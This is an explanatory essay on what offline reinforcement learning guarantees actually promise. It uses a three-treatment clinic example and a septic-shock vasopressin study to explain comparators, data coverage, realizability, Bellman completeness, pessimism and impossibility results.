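# What guarantees relative to a data-supported benchmark promise users

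## What does a guarantee relative to the data compare a system with?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns which action to take in each situation to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that the program's designers assign to what happens. Most such programs learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. In offline reinforcement learning, the program can't try actions and must learn from a fixed set of records of what somebody else decided and what happened as a result. Theorists have proved many results about offline programs, and most show that the learned rule for choosing actions is nearly as good as some other rule, provided certain things are true of the data and the model. How reassuring such a result is depends first on which other rule is used for the comparison.

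The main reason for working offline is to avoid harming people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point to medicine, online education and recommendation systems, where patients, students and users are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, and a program that experiments on real patients may harm them, especially early on, when it has the least data. Learning from existing records of normal operation puts nobody at new risk.

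Patients in septic shock usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used hourly records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a program to decide when to start vasopressin. They then applied the learned rule to the records of 10,217 patients from other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of these patients, whereas the doctors had started it in 31 per cent. The researchers also estimated that the rule would earn more reward than the doctors did. This is an estimate rather than a proved guarantee, although both are described in the same terms.

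### The basic terms

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Start vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose passes a certain level" is a policy. The behaviour policy is the one that produced the recorded decisions, whether a human or a machine made them. In the vasopressin study, it was the combined, unwritten habits of all the doctors at those five hospitals. The records are called logged data. A single entry might cover one hour of a patient's care: the vital signs, whether the doctor started the drug, and how the patient was an hour later. Offline learning means learning a policy from a fixed set of logged decisions with no new trials, as the program did when it learned from those charts without treating any patients.

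The expected return of a policy π, written J(π), is the total reward it would collect on average. Jiang and Xie define it as the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kalimouttou and colleagues set γ at 0.99 and built their reward from deaths in hospital, blood lactate, blood pressure, an organ-failure score and the norepinephrine dose, each with its own weight. In all of these results, "better" means scoring higher on a reward that someone chose. If there is only one decision, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, J is the success rate, so a treatment that works for 60 patients in 100 has J = 0.60.

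The guarantee compares the learned policy with a policy, or class of policies, called the comparator. The comparator could be "do what the doctors did", "give everyone the standard drug", or the best policy there is.

### A clinic with three treatments

To illustrate the remaining terms with numbers, suppose a clinic treated 10,404 patients for the same condition. It gave each patient one of three treatments, chosen without regard to anything about the patient, and recorded whether the treatment worked.

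| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Observed success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 or 0.40 |

The clinic cannot see the last column. Treatment C is the hardest to judge, because four patients are too few to tell whether its true rate is high or low. If the true rate is 0.90, four successes in four patients would occur about two times in three. If it is 0.40, they would occur about once in 39 tries, which is unlikely but still plausible. The standard exact 95 per cent confidence interval for four out of four extends down to just under 0.40.

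The support is the set of situations and actions that the data-collecting process had a positive probability of producing. Treatment C is just inside the support, and a treatment D that the clinic never stocks is outside it. A situation or action is either in the support or not, but data coverage, meaning how well the data represent what a given policy would encounter, is a matter of degree. Most of the interesting problems arise from differences in coverage.

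The usual measure of this is the coverage coefficient. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the smallest number K for which d(s,a) ≤ K·μ(s,a) for every situation s and action a. Here d(s,a) is how often the policy would take action a in situation s (with later steps counting for less, as before), and μ(s,a) is how often that pair appears in the data. For a policy that makes a single choice and always gives the same treatment, the coefficient is one divided by that treatment's share of the data. Taking the clinic's shares at face value, "always give A" has a coefficient of 1.04, "always give B" has 26, and "always give C" has 2,601, because it would use C 2,601 times as often as the clinic did. The coefficient for "always give D" is infinite.

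Realizability, an assumption about the model, holds if the true function to be learned lies in the class of functions the method can represent. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as the assumption that the modeller chose the right function class. If a treatment works best in middle age and the method can only fit straight lines, realizability fails. At the clinic it always holds, because a table of three numbers can represent any three success rates.

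In larger problems it is a real assumption, and a useful one, because the right model can make up for missing data. If a drug's effect rises in a straight line with the dose, results from patients on 100 mg and 300 mg determine the effect of 200 mg, even if no patient got 200 mg. The simple ratio above, which is infinite here, is then too pessimistic. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a refined coefficient that measures how much larger the model's errors can be where the policy goes than where the data are. But the promise about 200 mg now depends entirely on the assumption that the effect follows a straight line.

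### The common form, taken apart

With those terms in place the typical guarantee fits in a sentence. If the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset,

J(comparator) − J(learned policy) ≤ ε.

In one standard theorem that Jiang and Xie present, the error ε is, up to a constant factor,

V/(1 − γ) × √( K · log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ),

where V is the largest total reward possible, K is the comparator's coverage coefficient, n is the number of records, and |F| and |Π| count the candidate value functions and candidate policies that the method chooses among. The proof can wait. What matters for now is that five separate things are in play, and a reader who misses any one of them will take the result for something it isn't.

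In this theorem, the comparator can be any policy in the class Π, and the only coverage that affects the bound is that policy's. Older results required the data to cover every policy under consideration, good or bad, and the error grew with the worst coverage coefficient among them. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, explain why hospital data can't meet this requirement. Doctors rarely or never make decisions with a poor prognosis, so some bad policy always has an enormous coefficient, even when the records cover the good policies well. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) describes a guarantee against any comparator as the stronger and more desirable kind, but gives a simple-looking example where it is impossible because the model is known to be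 right only about the best policy.

The assumptions come in two kinds. Some concern the data: the records must cover the comparator, and most proofs also treat them as independent draws. Jiang and Xie call this a standard simplification (successive hours of one patient's stay depend on each other). Others concern the model, starting with realizability. The setup itself also assumes that next year's patients will respond to treatment as those in the log did, so this assumption is rarely listed. Only some combinations of assumptions are enough to learn from a reasonable amount of data, and Che (2025) tabulates them in *A Tutorial*. Two rows of the table share the same model and coverage assumptions, but learning is possible only in the row where the records are also whole case histories produced by a behaviour policy. Without that condition, there are cases that no method can solve.

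Rashidinejad and colleagues define J as an average over the situations in which people start, and it also averages over any randomness in the policy and luck in the outcome. J can be 0.68 even if a treatment works for nearly all younger patients and few older ones, so the inequality alone guarantees nothing to any particular person.

The confidence level, 1 − δ, is a probability over datasets. With δ = 0.05, if the clinic could repeat its history many times, with new patients and new chance outcomes, and train a policy on each resulting dataset, at least 95 per cent of those policies would be within ε of the comparator. It does not mean that a patient has a 95 per cent chance of a good result, or that the policy makes the right choice 95 per cent of the time. The clinic has only one dataset and can't tell whether it is one of the unlucky ones. Some results, including the main theorems of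 Rashidinejad and colleagues, drop δ and bound the average shortfall over all possible datasets, which is a weaker guarantee for someone worried about a single unlucky dataset.

The last part of the guarantee is the size of the error, ε, in units of the reward. At the clinic, ε = 0.05 would mean at most five extra failures per hundred patients compared with the comparator. The guarantee only limits how much worse the learned policy can be, so the policy may also turn out better than the comparator. A guarantee is uninformative if ε is too large. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so a guarantee with ε = 1 is true of every policy, including the worst one. Rashidinejad and colleagues write their bound as the smaller of 1 and a formula, which makes clear where the formula stops being informative. The constant factors that theorists often leave out also matter. In Xie and colleagues, the tolerance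 used to decide which models are still consistent with the data includes a factor of 139. With thousands of records rather than millions, a bound can easily be correct but too loose to be useful.

### The best policy, or the best one the data cover

The comparator determines more of what is promised than any of the other four parts. The literature uses two quite different comparators: the best possible policy and the best policy that the data cover. Both are described as "near-optimal", which makes them easy to confuse.

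A guarantee about the best possible policy requires assuming that the data cover that policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) calls this assumption necessary for that goal, but says it can be avoided by settling for the best covered policy. An example from *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows why the assumption is necessary. There are three possible actions, and the log contains only the first, which always earned nothing. In one possible world the second action is the good one, and in another the third is. The log is the same in both worlds, so any method has to behave the same way in both, and in at least one it falls short of the best action by at least half a unit of reward. The assumption is still standard. For example, *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning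 with KL Regularization* (October 2026) requires that the data cover the policy used for comparison, which is the best one under a score that also penalises distance from a reference policy.

Liu and colleagues take the other approach, which they call "doing the best with what we've got". Their method estimates how common each pair of situation and action is in the data, ignores every pair below a threshold, and aims for the best policy that almost never needs the ignored pairs. This seems to me the more sensible promise for most real datasets, but the comparator depends on a threshold that somebody has to pick. Treatment C makes up about 0.04 per cent of the clinic's log. With a threshold of 0.1 per cent, the best covered policy is "always give B". With the same patients and log but a threshold of 0.01 per cent, C counts as covered, and the comparator may be "always give C".

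Xie and colleagues describe this kind of guarantee as "best effort". When the data are rich, it comes close to a promise about the best possible policy. As the data get poorer, it weakens, in the worst case to no improvement over the behaviour policy. A reader who sees only the word "guarantee" can't tell which end of that range applies.

If the clinic gives everyone B, the success rate is 0.08 higher than with A, whatever the truth about C. B either matches the best possible policy (if C works 40 per cent of the time) or falls 0.22 short of it (if C works 90 per cent of the time), and the log is the same in both cases. The clinic also doesn't know that B's true success rate is 0.68. It has observed 280 successes in 400 patients, and the same table lists a treatment with a perfect record. What could it promise the next patient about B compared with A, and could it promise anything about C?

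## How does the proof work, and where is each assumption used?

The clinic can promise the next patient that B is slightly better than A, but nothing useful about C. Both conclusions come from the same short argument. The clinic puts an interval around each treatment's success rate and gives the treatment whose interval has the highest lower end. This rule is called pessimism because it chooses by lower bound rather than by best estimate. The proofs about long sequences of decisions have the same structure, but getting the intervals takes far more work and more assumptions.

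### The clinic's promise

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that an observed success rate is far from the true one. If n patients get a treatment and their outcomes are independent, the observed rate misses the true rate by more than w with probability at most 2·exp(−2nw²). The clinic wants all three intervals to be right at once with probability at least 95 per cent, so it allows each treatment a third of the remaining 5 per cent. Setting 2·exp(−2nw²) equal to 0.05/3 and solving for w gives

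w = √( ln 120 / (2n) ).

| Treatment | Patients | Observed rate | Half-width w | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.585 | 0.615 |
| B | 400 | 0.70 | 0.077 | 0.623 | 0.777 |
| C | 4 | 1.00 | 0.774 | 0.226 | 1 |

B has the highest lower bound, so the method picks B. To see what this guarantees, write R(x) for the true success rate of treatment x and L(x) for its lower bound, and suppose that all three intervals contain the true rates. Then for any treatment x,

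R(B) ≥ L(B) ≥ L(x), and

L(x) ≥ R(x) − 2w(x).

The first line holds because B's true rate is above its lower bound, and the method chose B for having the highest lower bound. The second holds because the true rate of x lies in an interval that starts at L(x) and is at most 2w(x) wide. Together they give R(x) − R(B) ≤ 2w(x). In words, the clinic's loss compared with any treatment is at most the width of that treatment's interval.

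Against A, the width is 0.031, so B causes at most about three more failures per hundred patients than A. Against C, the formula gives 1.55, but success rates can't differ by more than 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. If C really works 90 per cent of the time, B produces 22 fewer successes per hundred patients than C, and the guarantee allows this.

The intervals support a stronger claim about A than the theorem does. B's lower bound is above A's upper bound, so at the same 95 per cent confidence B is better than A by at least 0.007. The theorem gives a weaker guarantee because it uses only the number of patients who got each treatment, not their outcomes.

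The proof uses the assumptions about the data in only one step, the claim that the intervals contain the true rates. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent outcomes, and the clinic also needs its future patients to respond as the recorded ones did. Coverage affects only the width of the intervals, so the proof doesn't require it, and poor coverage makes the promise weak but not false. Treatment D, for example, has no records, so its interval runs from 0 to 1.

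### Why not pick the best estimate?

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves the general version of this result and explains what goes wrong without pessimism. Each treatment's observed rate is correct on average, but the highest observed rate is too high on average, because luck helps decide which treatment ranks first. Jin, Yang and Wang call this a spurious correlation between the errors and the choice.

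Suppose the clinic had ten rare treatments instead of one, each tried on four patients and each with a true success rate of 40 per cent. There is an 86 per cent chance that at least one of them works for three or more of its four patients, and so beats B's observed 70 per cent. A clinic that chose the treatment with the highest estimated success rate would then usually move everybody from a treatment that works for 68 per cent of patients to one that works for 40 per cent.

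If the clinic picks the treatment with the best estimate, its loss compared with x is at most w(x) plus the half-width of the treatment it picks. Here it would pick C, and the bound on its loss compared with A would be 0.79, even though it has 10,000 records of A. Choosing by the lower bound removes the picked treatment's half-width from the bound, so the guarantee for a well-recorded treatment no longer depends on how badly the clinic recorded the others.

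Pessimism alone doesn't determine which treatment patients get, though, because there are many valid ways to compute an interval. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use one that depends on how much the outcomes vary, with an extra term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This interval is tighter in large problems, but with the constants in their algorithm, the clinic would subtract at least 0.14 from B's observed rate and less than 0.03 from A's, and would give everyone A.

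### Why sequences are harder

In intensive care, doctors make a decision every hour, and each decision affects the patient's condition an hour later. To calculate an interval for a policy's value, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened under a sequence of decisions that the doctors may never have made.

Importance sampling is the most direct way to estimate the new policy's value. For each step in a recorded history, the researcher divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it. The product of these ratios is the history's weight, and the weighted average of the recorded returns is the estimate. It is correct on average as long as the behaviour policy gives positive probability to every action the new policy might take. The method doesn't model values, so it needs neither realizability nor Bellman completeness,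 but it does need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which hospitals rarely record.

The trouble is the size of the weights. If the ratio at each step is at most ρ, the weight after H steps can be as large as ρ^H. In the analysis that Jiang and Xie present, the error is, up to a constant factor,

V × √( ρ^H · log(1/δ) / n ),

where n now counts whole histories.

Their example is a problem with one situation, which never changes, and two actions, which the behaviour policy picks with equal probability. Suppose each history has 20 steps and the new policy always takes the first action. The ratio is then 2 at each step where the recorded action matches the new policy's and zero where it doesn't. About one history in a million matches at all 20 steps, and it gets a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Every other history gets a weight of zero. With 10,000 recorded histories, there is a 99 per cent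 chance that none of them matches, in which case the estimate is zero.

Yet those 10,000 histories contain about 100,000 records of each action in the only situation, which is more than enough to work out what each action earns. Importance sampling can't use these records separately because it weights each history as a whole. Jiang and Xie call this problem the curse of horizon. It is mild only for policies that barely differ from the behaviour policy. For example, a ratio of 1.05 at each step gives a largest weight of 2.7 after 20 steps.

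### How errors add up along the way

The proof avoids this problem by using the fact that different histories pass through the same situations. For a policy π, let Q(s,a) be the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following π from then on. Q(s,a) must equal the average of this step's reward plus γ times the value at the next step. Computing that average is called the one-step value update. For a candidate function f, the Bellman error at (s,a) is the gap between f(s,a) and its one-step update.

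Follow π through one history, and the candidate's mistake about the total reward breaks up into one piece per step:

f(s₀,a₀) − (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) = [f(s₀,a₀) − r₀ − γf(s₁,a₁)] + γ[f(s₁,a₁) − r₁ − γf(s₂,a₂)] + …

Every value of f after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Now average over all the histories that π might produce. The left side becomes the candidate's error about J(π), and each bracket becomes a Bellman error. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which gives

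error about J(π) = (average Bellman error where π goes) / (1 − γ).

This equality is exact. With γ = 0.95, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the error by 20, so a candidate that is 0.01 too high at every step is 0.20 too high overall. The factor can be 20 instead of a million because the errors add up over the steps, while importance sampling multiplies its ratios.

Nobody has run π, so a researcher can't measure Bellman errors where π goes, only on the data, which came from a different policy. Relating the two requires data coverage. If π's coverage coefficient is K, the average of any non-negative quantity along π's path is at most K times its average over the data. Applying this to the squared Bellman error shows that the typical error along π's path is at most √K times the typical error on the data.

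For example, suppose the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.01 and K is 10. Along π's path, it could be as high as 0.032, and after multiplying by 20, the error in the estimate of J(π) could be as high as 0.63. In this worst case, the candidate's errors are concentrated where π goes and all have the same sign. Jiang and Xie note that the bound can be surprisingly loose when overestimates and underestimates along the path cancel.

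### What the assumptions about the model do

We still need to find a candidate f whose Bellman error on the data is small. The obvious method can pick the wrong candidate even with unlimited data. It chooses the f that minimizes the sum, over all records, of the squared gap between f(s,a) and r + γf(s′,a′), where s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action π takes there.

Suppose all patients get a drug on Monday, and on Tuesday half are recovering and half are getting worse. Recovering patients earn a reward of 1 and the others 0, with no reward on Monday and no discounting. The true values are 0.5 on Monday, then 1 for recovering patients and 0 for the others on Tuesday. A wrong candidate also has 0.5 on Monday, but has 0.75 and 0.25 on Tuesday.

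| Candidate | Monday's squared gap | Tuesday's squared gap | Total | Best achievable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong values | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

The wrong candidate has half the total of the true one, because it understates how much Tuesday's outcomes differ and so makes Monday look more predictable. The total combines the candidate's inconsistency with luck in what happens next. To correct for the luck, we subtract from each candidate's total the smallest total that any function in the class could achieve when predicting the same targets. This puts the candidates in the right order, as the last column shows.

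The proof needs Bellman completeness for the subtraction. The best possible prediction of a candidate's targets is its one-step value update, so the class has to contain the update of every candidate in it. Realizability ensures that the class contains a function with no Bellman error. If both assumptions hold and the records are independent, the best candidate's root-mean-square Bellman error on the data is, up to a constant factor, V·√(log(|F|/δ)/n). Without completeness, a popular method that repeats the one-step update can diverge even with unlimited data and the true function in its class.

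### Covering every policy, or only the comparator

The steps so far estimate the value of one policy. To choose among many, a program could estimate every policy's value and pick the policy with the highest estimate. Jiang and Xie's Theorem 5 covers this method, which has the same weakness as picking the treatment with the best estimate. The proof requires a good estimate for whichever policy the program chooses, and that policy isn't known in advance, so the older results depend on the largest coverage coefficient in the class Π.

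Sometimes no dataset can make that coefficient small. Suppose there are two actions, and every sequence of actions leads to a different situation. After 20 steps there are 1,048,576 possible situations, so some of them must make up less than a millionth of the records for that step, however the researchers collect them. Some policy always reaches such a situation, which brings back the factor of a million. Recording every action equally often doesn't help much in large problems either. Che gives the example of the board game Go, where almost any position can be reached by some policy, so the coefficient would grow with the number of positions.

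Theorem 7 uses lower bounds instead. The clinic could calculate its lower bounds from patient counts, but here the coefficient K depends on where a policy would take patients, which nobody has observed. Xie and colleagues, who first proved this result, used a method that doesn't require knowing K. For each policy, the method keeps every candidate value function whose corrected error on the data is below a threshold. The policy's lower bound is the lowest value that any remaining candidate gives it, and the method picks the policy with the highest lower bound.

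The proof is the clinic's proof again:

J(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(comparator) ≥ J(comparator) − gap.

The first inequality requires a valid lower bound on the chosen policy's value. The method could choose any policy in Π, so Theorem 7 needs realizability for all of them, even the bad ones, meaning that the function class must contain each policy's true value function. If the class lacks the true function for a bad policy, all the remaining candidate functions may overestimate that policy's value, and the method may choose it.

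The middle inequality holds because the method picks the highest lower bound. This requires that a computer can find that bound, but it requires no assumption about the data or the model.

The last inequality requires the comparator's lower bound to be close to its true value. Only this step uses coverage or Bellman completeness, and it needs them only for the comparator. Without completeness, the correction subtracts too much, so wrong candidates look consistent and the method fails to rule them out. These candidates can make a policy's lower bound far too low. This weakens the guarantee when it happens to the comparator, but it does no harm for other policies, because underrating them only makes the method less likely to choose them.

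| What the proof needs | Theorem 5 (best estimate) | Theorem 7 (best lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Data coverage | every policy in Π | the comparator |
| Realizability | every policy in Π | every policy in Π |
| Bellman completeness | every policy in Π | the comparator |
| Coefficient in the bound | the largest in Π | the comparator's |

The comparator can partly leave the region that the data cover. Xie and colleagues split the loss into a part from inside that region and a part from outside it. The outside part depends on how often the comparator goes there and on how much the remaining candidates' predictions differ there. If the model is rigid enough that these predictions are all the same, the outside part is zero. As with the straight-line dose response, the predictions outside the region then rely on the model's assumptions to make up for the missing data.

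Jin and colleagues instead build their lower bound by subtracting a penalty at every pair of situation and action, with larger penalties where there are fewer relevant records. They prove that the loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path. For a single decision this is 2w, as in the clinic example. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this bound by more than a factor that grows with the length of the problem and the number of features in the model.

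They call their guarantee for linear models "assumption-free" because it assumes nothing about coverage. It still makes a strong assumption about the model, that the probabilities of the next situation are linear in features the researcher already knows. Jiang and Xie attribute the extra demand to the penalty. Subtracting it can produce a function outside the original class, so the class must contain the one-step update of every possible function, including those outside it. This requirement is much stronger than Bellman completeness.

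### What the bound comes to in practice

Theorem 7 gives the standard bound quoted earlier, V/(1 − γ) × √(K·log(|F||Π|/δ)/n). The 1/(1 − γ) comes from adding up errors over the steps, K from converting error on the data into error along the comparator's path, and the logarithm over n from estimating many candidates with limited data.

Take γ = 0.95, returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a coefficient of 10, a logarithm of 30 and a million recorded transitions (a transition is one step: a situation, an action, a reward and the next situation). Then the bound is

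20 × √(10 × 30 / 1,000,000) ≈ 0.35.

So even with a million transitions and every assumption true, the learned policy could be worse than the comparator by about a third of the whole scale. Reducing this bound to 0.05 would take 48 million transitions. If the comparator is the behaviour policy, K is 1 and the bound for a million transitions is 0.11. With the original comparator and γ = 0.99, the value in the vasopressin study, the first factor is 100 instead of 20. The bound is then 1.7, which is larger than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing.

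All of these figures leave out the constant factor. In Xie and colleagues' error bounds, the factor of 139 mentioned earlier and another of 231 appear under square roots. Even if every assumption about the model holds exactly, together they multiply the result by at least 27. The 0.35 becomes more than 9 on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the bound rules out nothing with fewer than about 87 million transitions.

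A logarithm of 30 is also optimistic. With δ = 0.05, it allows about 730,000 candidate value functions and the same number of policies. For a neural network with a million 32-bit parameters, counting the functions it can represent gives a logarithm of about 22 million and a bound of about 300 before any constants. Theorists have finer ways to measure the size of a class, but these don't easily solve the problem of scale.

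The learned policy may do much better than the bound suggests, because the bound has to hold for the worst problem that satisfies the assumptions. Yin and Wang point out that offline methods often do far better in practice than such bounds suggest. One reason is that K is the largest ratio anywhere on the comparator's path, even if the ratio is small almost everywhere else. Their bound instead weights each situation and action by how often the best policy encounters it and by how much the outcome varies. When outcomes are perfectly predictable, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n, so ten times the data gives a tenth of the error. But this version applies to problems small enough to keep a separate count for every situation and action.

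People also don't run the method in Theorem 7 itself, because it has to compare every policy in the class, which is impossible in large problems. Xie and colleagues give a faster version with its own guarantee, but in general its error shrinks only with the fifth root of n, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of four times. Programmers who use neural networks in either this method or the one from Jin and colleagues usually replace the hard steps with approximations, which Jiang and Xie say break the theoretical guarantees. So a hospital that trains a neural network with a "provably" pessimistic method and these approximations isn't guaranteed even the 0.35.

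## Can a user tell whether the assumptions hold?

A user can only partly tell whether the assumptions hold. Anyone with the records can find some of the gaps in them. But several assumptions in the proofs can be false without leaving any sign in the data, and the program will still produce a policy that looks reasonable.

### Wrong answers from unlimited data

Fitted value estimation, the popular method mentioned earlier, starts from a guess of the value function. It computes a target for every record (the reward plus γ times the guessed value of the next situation), fits a new function to those targets by least squares, and repeats. According to Jiang and Xie, *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) showed that this method can diverge even with infinite data, exact fitting and a function class that contains the true function.

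The standard example has two situations and no rewards, so both have a true value of 0. The first situation always leads to the second, and the second always leads to itself. The class contains every function that gives the first situation the value w and the second 2w, including the true function (w = 0). Half of the records come from each situation, and γ is 0.95.

Both situations lead to the second, so both have a target of 0.95 × 2w = 1.9w. Only the zero function in the class gives the two situations equal values, so least squares cannot fit both targets exactly, and the best fit replaces w with 1.14w. Each round therefore makes the error 14 per cent larger, and after 50 rounds it is 700 times as large.

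A programmer would notice that, but one who starts from w = 0.1 and stops after ten rounds gets values of 0.37 and 0.74, which look like ordinary success rates. Bellman completeness fails here, because the update of (w, 2w) is (1.9w, 1.9w), which is outside the class. Coverage isn't the problem. A policy that starts in the first situation spends 5 per cent of its discounted time there and 95 per cent in the second, so its coverage coefficient is only 1.9. If the records had the same 5 to 95 split as the policy, each round would multiply the error by 0.96 and the method would converge.

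Switching to another method can remove the divergence. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) recommends gradient methods, which move steadily towards the minimum of a fixed error measure. It also describes an example, due to Kolter, in which the class doesn't contain the true function and the solution can be arbitrarily far from the true values. Users get less warning of such an error when the program settles on a stable wrong answer than when its estimates grow without bound.

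A user also can't infer much from another method's convergence. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives two tiny problems with zero rewards. In the first, Q-learning, which adjusts its estimates in small steps instead of refitting them, reaches the right answer in one step, while repeated fitting multiplies its error by about −4 each round. In the second, repeated fitting converges, but Q-learning multiplies its error by −4 because its step size is too large for the features.

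### When no method can succeed

Divergence is a fault of particular methods, so a better one might avoid it. But Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that good coverage and realizability aren't enough for any method, and Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

Their problem has two actions and a class of only two candidate functions. The class contains the true value function of every policy, and the coverage coefficient is at most 16 for every policy. Even so, any method with fewer than about S^(1/3) records, where S is the number of situations, loses a fixed fraction of the largest possible return in at least one version of the problem. If 60 yes-or-no facts describe a patient, S is 2⁶⁰ and its cube root is about a million. With 90 facts it is about a billion. (These figures leave out a constant factor.)

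The difficulty arises because the data cover too much, including situations that no policy can reach, as might happen if a hospital pooled its records with those of a very different ward. Nothing in the log marks these situations as unreachable, and they create misleading correlations with the reachable ones.

Foster and colleagues also prove a version for data that real policies produced, where the number of records needed is at least a constant times the smallest of roughly S^(1/3), 2^(C/32) and 2^(1/(1−γ)). Here C is the largest coverage coefficient allowed. This bound is much weaker when coverage is good. With C = 64, 2^(C/32) is only 4, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. With C = 640 and γ = 0.95, the second and third quantities are both about a million.

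These results require the class to be accurate for every policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* gives an example in which the class is accurate only for the best policy, and no method can match the comparator even though the data cover it well.

On Monday a patient gets drug U or drug V. On Tuesday the patient has one of a huge number of test profiles. Half of the profiles always lead to condition A on Wednesday, and the other half always lead to condition B. One drug produces only profiles that lead to A and the other produces only profiles that lead to B, but nobody knows which drug does which. On Wednesday the doctor chooses treatment x, y or z.

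Drug U earns 0.6 on average on Monday, and V earns 0.5. In condition B, the best treatment is z, which earns 1. In condition A, z earns 0, one of x and y earns 1, and the other earns −2. The doctors gave U and V equally often and always chose z, so the log has no information about x or y. The comparator is "give the drug that leads to B, then z". It earns 1.6 if that drug is U and 1.5 if it is V, and its coverage coefficient is 2.

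To match the comparator, a method must determine which drug leads to B. The records are separate one-day transitions, so some link a drug to a profile and others link a profile to a condition. The method needs to find a profile that appears in both sets. With a trillion possible profiles, it would need about a million records of each kind to be likely to find one.

Knowing the best policy's value function doesn't help. That policy earns 1 in condition A, by choosing correctly between x and y, and 1 in condition B, by choosing z. Every profile therefore has the same value, so the correct value function doesn't show which profiles lead to A and which lead to B, and the method can only guess. If it guesses wrong and then chooses z, it earns about 1 less than the comparator. Guessing between x and y in condition A is even worse, since the possible payoffs, 1 and −2, average to −0.5.

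The pessimistic guarantee described earlier (Jiang and Xie's Theorem 7) avoids this problem because it requires the class to contain every policy's value function. The policy "always choose z" has value 0 from half of the profiles and 1 from the rest, so a small class that contains this policy's value function already provides much of the missing information.

Whole case histories would also solve this example, because each one shows both the drug and the condition. But the paper has a related lower bound for competing with the best policy, and it holds even with whole histories. Its construction adds days on which half of the doctors' recorded decisions reassign patients at random among profiles of both kinds. In a problem with 24 steps, only about one history in a million contains no such reassignment.

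That lower bound holds even when the class is Bellman complete and the data cover the best policy. "Enough" means that the amount of data needed doesn't grow with the number of situations.

| Value functions in the class | Data cover | Extra condition | Enough to learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| every policy's | every policy | none | no |
| the best policy's | every policy | Bellman completeness | yes |
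| every policy's | one good policy | Bellman completeness | yes |
| the best policy's | the best policy | Bellman completeness, linear class | yes |
| the best policy's | the best policy | Bellman completeness, general class | no |
| the best policy's | the best policy | class contains the coverage ratios, and the best action is clearly better than the second best | yes |

Someone who reads that "realizability and coverage hold" can't tell which row applies. In the last row, the strength of the guarantee also depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions. The paper's method adapts to that gap without needing its size as an input, which is convenient for the programmer, but a user can then have a valid guarantee with no way to find out how strong it is.

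### Why a bigger model or more data may not help

A richer model can violate Bellman completeness even when a simpler one satisfies it. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, a programmer whose model is too simple can switch to a richer one, which needs more data but is at least as likely to contain the truth.

Replacing a neural network with a larger one could make completeness fail or make it hold, because enlarging a class of functions can do either. For the two situations from the start of this section, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, since the update of zero is zero. Adding a function with a value of 1 for the first situation and 2 for the second breaks completeness, because its update is 1.9 for both, which isn't in the class. If the class instead contains every possible pair of values, completeness holds again.

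Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding one function to the class can cause a loss of performance that more data does not reduce. They liken completeness to a separate realizability assumption for every function in the class, and explain how large a class this could require. Suppose a modeller with no special knowledge needs e³⁰ functions to be sure of including one unknown target. The logarithm of the class size is then 30, as in the earlier bound. Under completeness, each of those functions produces a new target that the class must also include. The logarithm of the size of a class large enough for all of them would be about e³⁰, or ten trillion.

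Jiang and Xie are more hopeful. If the modeller can list candidate models of how patients' conditions change, and the true one is on the list, the modeller can build a nearly complete and only moderately larger class by repeatedly adding each candidate's updates. The two accounts are compatible because they start from different amounts of knowledge. Modellers who already know a lot about the dynamics can achieve completeness easily, but they also have the least need for offline learning.

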